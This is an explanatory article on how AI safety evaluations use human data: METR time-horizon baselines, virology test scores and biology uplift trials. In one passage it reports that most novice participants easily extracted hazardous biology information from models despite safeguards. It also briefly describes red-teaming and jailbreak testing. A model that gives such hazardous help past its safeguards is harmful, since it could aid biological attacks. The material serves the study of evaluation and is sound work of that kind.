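# AI Safety Evaluations That Need Fresh Human Data, and Who Sustains Them

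## What human reference data are and why they go out of date

An AI safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, whether it behaves as its developer intends, or whether the safeguards around it hold. Many of these tests yield a number that means little until somebody has measured people as well. Take a model that scores about 60% on a test of virology. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the document in which the company behind the Grok models reported its safety tests, Grok 4.1 scored 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. On a school exam that would be a mediocre mark. But expert virologists score about 22% on this test, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that people with little or no experience of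 complex biology experiments averaged 5.1% with ordinary internet access. So 61% is nearly three times what an expert manages and about twelve times what a novice manages. (The comparison is a little loose: xAI ran only the text questions, and did not state whether the expert figure covers the same ones.)

Two similar scores can also mean different things when compared with human scores. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists 66% for Grok 4.20 on a test of reading figures from biology papers and 67% on a test about genetic cloning. Human experts score 77% and 60% respectively, so the model is below them at reading figures and above them at cloning. xAI seems to have missed this, because the card states that the model is below people on both tests. That sentence closely matches one in the Grok 4.1 card, which was true at the time because Grok 4.1 scored 46% on cloning.

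Human reference data are the measurements of people needed to interpret an evaluation's result. They are often missing. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 image-understanding tests and found that 49 included a comparison with people, but only one of those stated a time limit for the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to report how many people took part, what qualified them, how the developer recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. Developers with no human comparison have to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

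### Four kinds of data and the decisions they inform

A human baseline records how well, or how fast, a defined group of people does the same task as the model. These people, called baseliners, are often experts. For the virology test, they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and help from colleagues. Baselines help developers decide whether a model has reached expert level in a dangerous field and so needs stronger safeguards. xAI cited its biology and chemistry results when it added filters to block requests for restricted knowledge. Researchers also use timed baselines to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

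Uplift is the change in what people can do when they have AI, compared with similar people who lack it. Uplift studies usually assign participants at random to a group with AI or to a control group, which typically keeps ordinary internet access. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards must be. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to the stricter safety level the company gave Claude Opus 4. The term can be confusing, however. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next, with no people involved. Uplift can also be negative. In an earlier trial by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced software developers took 19% longer when using the AI tools of early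 2025.

Red-teaming means trying to defeat a model's safeguards or make it misbehave, in order to find weaknesses. The results help developers decide whether the safeguards are good enough to ship and what to repair first. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize most exercises for stopping as soon as harmful text appears and rarely measuring what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. A successful attack therefore shows that a safeguard can be defeated, but not how much harm could result.

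Panels are groups of people whom researchers recruit to answer surveys or take part in experiments, often repeatedly. A developer needs one to learn how the public judges a model's answers and whose preferences the model should follow by default. In *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations*, Prolific advertises a pool of over 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries and argues that overall rankings of models hide systematic disagreement between populations. Prolific has an interest in this argument because it sells access to participants, but any average can hide such disagreement.

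Many of these decisions depend on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the wording of some thresholds. OpenAI watches for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, and Anthropic for models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Both phrases compare people who have the model with people who don't, so applying them requires a figure for how well people do without it. According to the guidelines for randomised trials, many thresholds also don't specify whether the people without the model already have some other AI. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 65.5% on the virology test and describes the model's hazardous knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold", but its biology results give neither a human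 score nor a value for the threshold.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Write $p_{AI}$ for the success rate with AI and $p_{C}$ for the success rate of the control group. Uplift is then either a difference or a ratio:

$$D = p_{AI} - p_{C} \qquad\qquad U = \frac{p_{AI}}{p_{C}}$$

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored 27.7% on the virology test with AI and 5.1% without it, a difference of 22.6 percentage points and a ratio of 5.4. On a companion test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, a difference of 30.9 points and a ratio of 4.0. AI therefore helped more on the pathogen test when measured by the difference, but more on the virology test when measured by the ratio. Both measures are valid. The difference shows how many extra successes there were in a given number of attempts, and the ratio shows how much people improved relative to what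 they could already do.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they propose treating that as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny. This is sensible when the control group is large, but a small group can have no successes by chance. One trial they reviewed had eight people in each group. At that size, a control group whose true success rate is 25% will have no successes about one time in ten. The ratio also has a ceiling, because success rates stop at 100%. Once more than a fifth of the control group succeeds, no model can reach a ratio of 5, which they give as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern.

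Odds ratios, which compare successes per failure in the two groups, can also mislead readers. Zhang and colleagues' headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracies were about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, so the ratio of accuracies is nearer 3.5. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) nonetheless lists the 4.16 in the same table as a 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, which is a ratio of task scores.

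### Four causes of staleness

Stale data no longer describe the people, tools, tasks or opinions they stand for. The most obvious cause is that models improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial whose participants used models that newer ones have since overtaken. The available models can also change during a trial. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection. They added it to the available tools, and 11% of participants used it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. One described a model that began to refuse far more requests after an update, when the team no longer had access to the earlier version.

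People's skills and everyday tools change too. Another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Search engines now include AI as well. Zhang and colleagues had to send their control group to Google's plain "Web" tab to avoid AI-written summaries, so the group represented people searching the web of a few years ago. Unaided people are also becoming hard to find. In the repeat trial that METR began in August 2025, 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

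Test items wear out by leaking and by saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart or limits what they might do. Leaks affect people as well as models. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from one test posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on it early. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put both processes into one formula for how well item $j$ separates the leading models:

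$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)\,(1 - z_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $c$ is the ability of the best current models, and $z_j$ runs from 0 to 1 as the item leaks or developers tune their models towards it. The function $\phi$ peaks at zero, where difficulty matches ability. As $c$ rises, an item that was once at the peak loses value, and a fully leaked item has no value however hard it is. New items then have to come from scarcer experts. Much of this has already happened in biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models mostly scored below experts on public multiple-choice tests in early 2023 and have since clearly passed them on most. The expert scores still describe experts accurately, but they no longer set an upper limit on the danger.

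Opinions and threats also change. A survey records what people thought when they answered it, and they may change their minds after another year of living with the technology. Attackers invent new methods, so xAI keeps updating the set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) that it tests Grok 4.5 against. As Paskov and colleagues note, better open-source models also change the relevant comparison, because someone without access to the newest commercial model can use one of them instead.

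### What can serve again and what cannot

Some human data can be reused for every new model, which only has to answer the same questions. The model cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 both report the same expert score of 22% on the virology test, which xAI took from earlier work. Such a score stays useful as long as the test questions do, provided the aim is to compare the model with an expert who has no AI. However, xAI warned that its human figures probably underestimate experts with experience in a question's particular domain.

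Results from the AI group of an uplift trial cannot be reused in this way, because they reflect people using one particular model. "You'd have to recruit a new group of participants," one researcher told Paskov and colleagues. The control group uses no model, so its results could serve for a second trial a few weeks later with the same tasks and similar people, but they go out of date as people and their tools change. Red-team findings are specific to the model and safeguards attacked, although testers can replay old attacks against a new system. A survey of public opinion can be compared with several models until opinion changes, but an experiment in which people talk to a model must be rerun for each new model.

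Vaccaro and colleagues suggest reducing repeat trials by fitting a regression that predicts uplift from a model's scores on ordinary tests, and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. The idea is reasonable, but there is little data to fit the regression on. Their review covers nine evaluations, of which five report a ratio and one released its data. The forecasts would also reflect the skills and tools of the people in the old trials, and they would stop changing once models score near the maximum on the ordinary tests.

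### How old data mislead: an invented example

In a hypothetical trial, novices attempt a hazardous planning task. Half of those with AI succeed, compared with a quarter of the control group, a ratio of 2. A year later, the model and its users' success rate are unchanged, but ordinary web search has improved, and 40% of a new control group would succeed. All figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | With AI | Control | Difference | Ratio |
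|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 2 |
| A year later, old control group reused | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 2 |
| A year later, fresh control group | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 1.25 |
| Stronger model, web search unchanged | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 3 |
| Stronger model, better web search | 75% | 40% | 35 points | 1.9 |

An evaluation that reuses the old control group still gives a ratio of 2, when the true ratio is 1.25. It wrongly attributes to the model help that people now get from a search engine.

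The opposite error arises when the model changes but the trial is not repeated. If web search has not changed, but the developer releases a stronger model and cites the old trial in its defence, the old ratio is 2 when a new trial would have found 3. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, and on that view this is the worse mistake. In practice web search and the model both change, as in the last row, and then the choice of formula matters. The ratio has fallen below its original value while the difference has grown from 25 points to 35, so the danger would appear to have eased slightly under a threshold written as a ratio but grown under one written as a difference.

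One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried that even fresh control groups could lead to a "boiling frog" problem. If every control group gets the ordinary tools of its year, and those tools contain more and more AI, each new model may add only a little to the one before, while the share of untrained people who can do the hazardous task climbs from 25% to 40% to 75%. The ratio of 1.25 correctly describes what the model adds today, but not how much easier the task has become since the first trial. The old control group, clearly dated, is the right one to keep for that comparison.

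## Timing and scoring experts: human baselines

A human baseline can be a score or a time. Developers can use a score, such as the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, to see when a model has passed the experts, but it is much less useful after that. Times are useful over a wider range because a ten-second task and a week-long task fit on the same scale. METR built its time horizon on this idea and uses it mainly to assess the risks of models that can act with little supervision.

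### From timed attempts to a time horizon

METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent (a model running in software that lets it take many steps by itself), and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. An automatic scorer then checks the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

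METR discards the attempts that failed and takes the geometric mean of the rest. If three baseliners succeed in 4, 6 and 9 hours, the length of the task is

$$(4 \times 6 \times 9)^{1/3} = 216^{1/3} = 6 \text{ hours}$$

The ordinary average would be 6.3 hours. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average, and real baseliners' times vary more than these three. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

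Next, the model attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and the scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success and $t$ is the human time for the task. Each model has its own fitted $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is $h / 4^{1/\beta}$. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and reported 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. That ratio implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon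 would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes and a predicted success rate of about 23% on eight-hour tasks.

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for models from 2019 to 2025.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually work several times faster than people, and their success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded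 or all failed, whereas a curve like METR's would predict about 60%. Human time therefore ranks tasks by difficulty fairly well on average, but it leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for a particular model.

The ranking also holds only for the kind of work tested. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR's software tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents did worse on messier ones. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an employee or a hacker does in a day.

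### When errors in human times cancel out

METR's baseliners come to each task without background, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. METR also expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Suppose, then, that the right time for every task is the recorded time multiplied by a constant $c$. Replacing $t$ with $ct$ and $h$ with $ch$ leaves the fitted curve exactly as it was, because

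$$\ln(ch) - \ln(ct) = \ln h - \ln t$$

Every model's horizon is therefore multiplied by $c$ as well. If $c$ is one half, horizons of 3 and 6 hours become 1.5 and 3 hours. The second model still has twice the horizon of the first, and their release dates are the same as before, so the doubling time is unchanged. The forecast date for a month-long horizon is later, but only by one doubling time.

This fails when the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task recorded as taking time $t$ really takes $c\,t^{\gamma}$. A recorded horizon of $h$ should then be $c\,h^{\gamma}$, and a recorded doubling time of $d$ should be $d/\gamma$. For example, if tasks recorded as one hour really take one hour but tasks recorded as 16 hours take 8, $\gamma$ is 3/4, and a recorded doubling time of four months should be 5.3 months.

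This matters more over a short stretch of the trend than a long one. In January 2026, METR argued that an error of this kind would have little effect on the doubling time, because its tasks spanned a factor of about 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. An error of a factor of two between the shortest and longest tasks would add or remove only one of them. However, the horizon doubled only 2.4 times between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the estimates for two-hour tasks were right but the 12-hour tasks really took six hours, one of those doublings would disappear. METR's Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no human baseline.

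### How estimates replaced measured times

METR's original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks, and the suite it released in January 2026 has 228. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the two suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests of the method.

If METR never asked anyone to attempt a task under timed conditions, or nobody who tried completed it, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. For other tasks, METR uses the time somebody took while checking that the task worked. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, had no usable measured time. These included 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (84%), but only about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks (20%). The newest models' horizons depend most on the long tasks.

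METR (2026) compared estimates of task length with successful baselines collected later, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could thus plausibly take 4 hours or 64. Single baseline attempts were not much more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about three. Under METR's model of the noise, 80% of four-person averages would be within a factor of 1.65. The estimates are probably less accurate overall, because METR could test them only on tasks that somebody had completed.

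Noise in the human times also biases the horizons of the best models. Some tasks rank among the longest because an error inflated their times, so most of the longest times are probably overestimates. METR estimated the effect by adding artificial noise to the human times, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the leading models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Capping all tasks at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

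By February 2026, METR (2026) considered the new suite nearly saturated. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the figure literally, despite working at METR, partly because the times for long tasks were guesses. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

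The next suite, used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), had much longer tasks. Some took up to 200 hours, or five full working weeks for one person. METR staff reported formal baselines for three tasks, so almost all of the suite's human times rest on estimates or informal timings. The doubling time for horizons was 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, with a range from about fivefold to more than fiftyfold.

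Three baselines are too few to show whether the estimates overstate how long the longest tasks take. If they overstate it as much as in the example above, where 16 hours should be 8, the true doubling time is 4.8 months, still well under the earlier figure of seven. For the doubling time to be seven months, tasks recorded as 200 hours would have to take only about 15, assuming that the one-hour tasks are right and the error grows steadily with length. A consistent 13-fold overestimate seems unlikely given METR's record with shorter tasks. Growth has therefore probably sped up, but with so few baselines, it is very uncertain by how much.

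### Failed attempts, weak incentives and AI help

METR's decision to discard failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose a fourth baseliner in the earlier example gave up after 10 hours. METR would still record 6 hours. Counting the failure as a 10-hour success would give 6.8 hours, and even that is too low, because this person would have needed more than 10 hours. Survival analysis can include such attempts, because its statistical methods handle times known only to exceed some value. METR left failures out because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. That justifies excluding some failures, but probably not all of them.

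The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for noise lowers them, so the errors from ignoring failed attempts and from noise may partly cancel out.

Incentives also affect the recorded times. A baseliner paid by the hour has little reason to hurry, which makes the times too long. METR's request to work quickly helps with this, but not with baseliners who give up on tedious tasks. Some of them would have succeeded slowly, and because METR discards failed attempts, losing those successes makes the times too short. People with a job, a large sum of money or a criminal plan at stake might finish much sooner than these contractors, or persist with a task that most of them would abandon.

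If baseliners have help from AI, their times no longer measure human work alone. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial were slower with AI, but with better tools the effect has probably reversed. Times recorded with AI would then make tasks look shorter and models' horizons smaller. The trend in horizons could also be distorted if people worked alone on the older, shorter tasks but used AI on the newer, longer ones, because the error would then depend on task length and no longer cancel out. Baselines should therefore record which tools people used, especially now that many developers don't want to work without AI.

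### What independent reanalyses found

METR's analysis treats human times as exact, and ErnestScribbler mainly examined what happens if they are uncertain. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by a modest 14%. A systematic error mattered far more. If the baseliners as a group were too fast or too slow by as much as individuals usually differ from each other, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, as the algebra for a constant error would suggest.

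METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. METR's software baseliners had more experience than those in machine learning or cybersecurity, which is some reason to suspect uneven skill. If stronger baseliners timed the long tasks, the recorded times would be shorter than the people who timed the easy tasks would have needed, and horizons would be growing faster than the published trend. This bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

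Nguyen and Fithian took the human times as given and asked whether they track difficulty for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve shared by all AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on held-out tasks better than the version of METR's model they compared it with, and its estimates for some AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

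This affects how to read the chart more than it affects the overall trend, which they did not dispute. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the rescaled points almost matched METR's. METR's chart thus seems to track ability well even where its units are misleading. They also warned that the pattern may not hold for longer tasks, and that there could be another flat stretch beyond the present range of about 30 hours.

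The choice of tasks can matter as much as the human times, and METR considers it the largest source of uncertainty. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and cautioned that the resulting horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the type of task.

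Extrapolating the trend is even less reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to the data from the 228-task suite. All four fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The evidence that time horizons have grown rapidly so far is good, and much stronger than the evidence for any single model's horizon or for a date when horizons will reach a month.

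### Faults in published baselines

METR's baselines have had unusually close scrutiny, partly because METR publishes data from its runs. Most baselines come with much less information. *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, using criteria drawn from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. It concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and models, including the common claim that a model is "superhuman".

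The checklist covers human baselines from design to publication. Researchers should define the population the participants represent, recruit enough of them, and check the quality of their work. People and models should answer the same questions under comparable conditions, with the same scoring. Researchers should report the uncertainty in both the human and model results, and describe the participants, their instructions and their pay in enough detail for others to judge the comparison.

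In an invented example, five baseliners average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With only five people, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 19 points either way. A model that scores 80% beats the sample average, but five scores are too few to conclude that it beats the average of the population the five people came from. Readers cannot see this uncertainty if a paper reports only the two averages.

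METR does well on some of these criteria and poorly on others. It describes its baseliners, gives people and agents largely the same instructions, and scores both automatically. However, it has only about four attempts per task, and it computes its published intervals as if each human time were exact. METR has been open about both limitations, and describes baselining as very expensive.

### A scored baseline: the Virology Capabilities Test

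Specialised knowledge makes it harder to choose the right baseliners. A virologist who works on influenza may know little about growing a herpesvirus, so their low score on herpesvirus questions would not show how well experts in that field perform. The Virology Capabilities Test therefore matches people to questions in their own specialties. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the test by collecting 322 questions from dozens of virologists with doctorates. The questions, many with images, concern problems in laboratory work and draw on practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out.

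Each expert then answered only questions tailored to their own sub-areas of virology, and the experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested at the time, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts within the experts' own sub-areas. This is a stronger result than most claims of expert-level performance because the experts were tested on what they knew best. xAI's caution that such baselines may be too low still partly applies, since a sub-area is much broader than a single laboratory protocol.

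Models have since moved further ahead, with Grok 4.5 scoring 65.5%, about three times the expert average. The average was useful for showing that models had passed the typical expert, but it can't show whether a model at 65% is appreciably more dangerous than one at 44%. It also hides how much experts differ. About one in seventeen did better than o3, so the best experts probably score far above 22%, and a baseline of only those experts would be much higher.

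The short time limit and the ban on asking colleagues also held the experts back. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally consult colleagues and might spend days on the problem. The score therefore describes a competent specialist working alone for a short time. That is a sensible comparison for a model that answers in seconds, but a motivated expert could do better. The score also does not measure harm, because someone trying to grow a dangerous virus needs materials, equipment and manual skill as well as a correct diagnosis. They can also repeat a failed experiment with one thing changed, which neither people nor models can do on a written test.

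## Controlled trials of AI help in biology

A low score on a biology test can be reassuring, because a model that cannot answer specialists' questions has little expertise to pass on. Developers could no longer make this argument once models outscored most experts in early 2025. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because users might be unable to act on its answers. METR (2026) concluded that tests alone are no longer enough, and that someone has to measure what people can do with a model.

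Two earlier studies had tried this when models were much weaker. In 2024 the research organisation RAND reported on 15 teams that planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using AI models from summer 2023. According to the summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher with AI and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies scored written work, so neither could show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

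### The Active Site trial

In June 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience began eight weeks of work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from fields related to biology. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group.

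*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes five tasks that represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure the RNA in a sample. They were not taught how to do the tasks, but they received a goal for each one, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt the tasks as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

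The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which involved cells, DNA and a virus. Active Site registered this outcome before the trial began, so it could not choose a more favorable one afterwards. But it filed the detailed analysis plan after the trial started, and it lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the trial ended. It did both before the analysts knew which participants had AI, and the people who scored the samples didn't know either.

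Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The statistical test asked only whether AI had helped, and gave P = 0.759. If AI made no difference at all, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about three times in four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

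| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). That result deserves some caution, because having AI might have affected who kept attending, and the team did not adjust for testing several tasks.

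The results looked better for AI on the intermediate steps. Active Site split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounted for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. On the preregistered halfway marks, AI users were ahead on every task except virus production.

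Most forecasters had expected much higher completion rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, compared with 8% and 16% for the experienced forecasters. The virologists' error about the control group is striking because it is about how hard their own field is for beginners, not about AI.

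The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought a future trial with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without would justify raising the estimate to 0.7%.

### What nine completions can exclude

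Nine completions are too few to estimate the ratio of completion rates well. The observed ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. The difference between the rates is estimated much more precisely, with an interval, calculated from the same counts, from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial therefore rules out the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts, but it doesn't rule out a doubling from a low base. That could still matter if many people were trying.

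Active Site had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, which groups of 75 would have been enough to distinguish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 90% reliability Active Site wanted would take roughly 350 people per group.

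The team therefore pooled the five tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The pooled result is better evidence against a very large effect than the core outcome is, because it draws on far more successes. The analysis assumes that AI helps to a broadly similar degree across the tasks.

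Neither 5.2% nor 6.6% is an estimate of how many novices could make a dangerous virus. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt most tasks separately. Someone outside the trial would have to find a laboratory and materials, do the work without those simplifications, and join the tasks into one project. But they could also take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow.

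### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a far larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between having AI and only the internet. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

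Across eight sets of tasks, the odds ratio in favour of novices with AI was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), or about 3.5 as a ratio of accuracies. Experts working without AI were scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting hazardous information from the models despite the safeguards.

Yet the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, participants with AI scored about 16 points lower than o3 had by itself, although o3 was one of the models available to them. They would probably have scored higher by copying o3's answers. They may have distrusted correct answers, chosen badly when models disagreed, or asked their questions poorly.

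The written results come from only ten people, too few to represent novices in general, although comparing each person with and without AI removes much of the effect of differences in ability. Participants also knew when they had AI, and most of those on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for good answers, so they might have tried less hard on questions they had to research without it. One of the long tasks probably understates AI's effect, because everyone, including the control group, received the key scientific paper at the start.

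### Why the laboratory and computer results differ

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a ratio of 3.5 is well above 2.62, the upper limit for a typical laboratory task. An obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes physical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, or what healthy cells look like.

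But physical skill can't be the whole explanation, because AI helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique, and least with assembling DNA, which involves a good deal of reading sequences and choosing materials. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. So the models' knowledge was also less reliable on this task than one would expect from their test scores.

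How well people use a model also matters. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model could comment on, say, a photograph of struggling cells. The AI group's confidence that AI was helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had experience testing models or writing prompts. However, the Active Site participants who used AI most were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have changed much.

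The two studies also scored different things. A correct answer from the model earns full marks on a written question, but in the laboratory it is one step among many, and a later mistake can undo it. Active Site's control group also had 156 hours to learn from failed experiments. People answering written questions never find out which answers were wrong, so a correct answer from the model helps them more.

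The laboratory trial is the better guide to the danger a beginner posed in mid-2025. The computer study better shows how much knowledge a beginner can get from a model. That knowledge would matter most for someone who already has the practical skills or can pay others to do the laboratory work.

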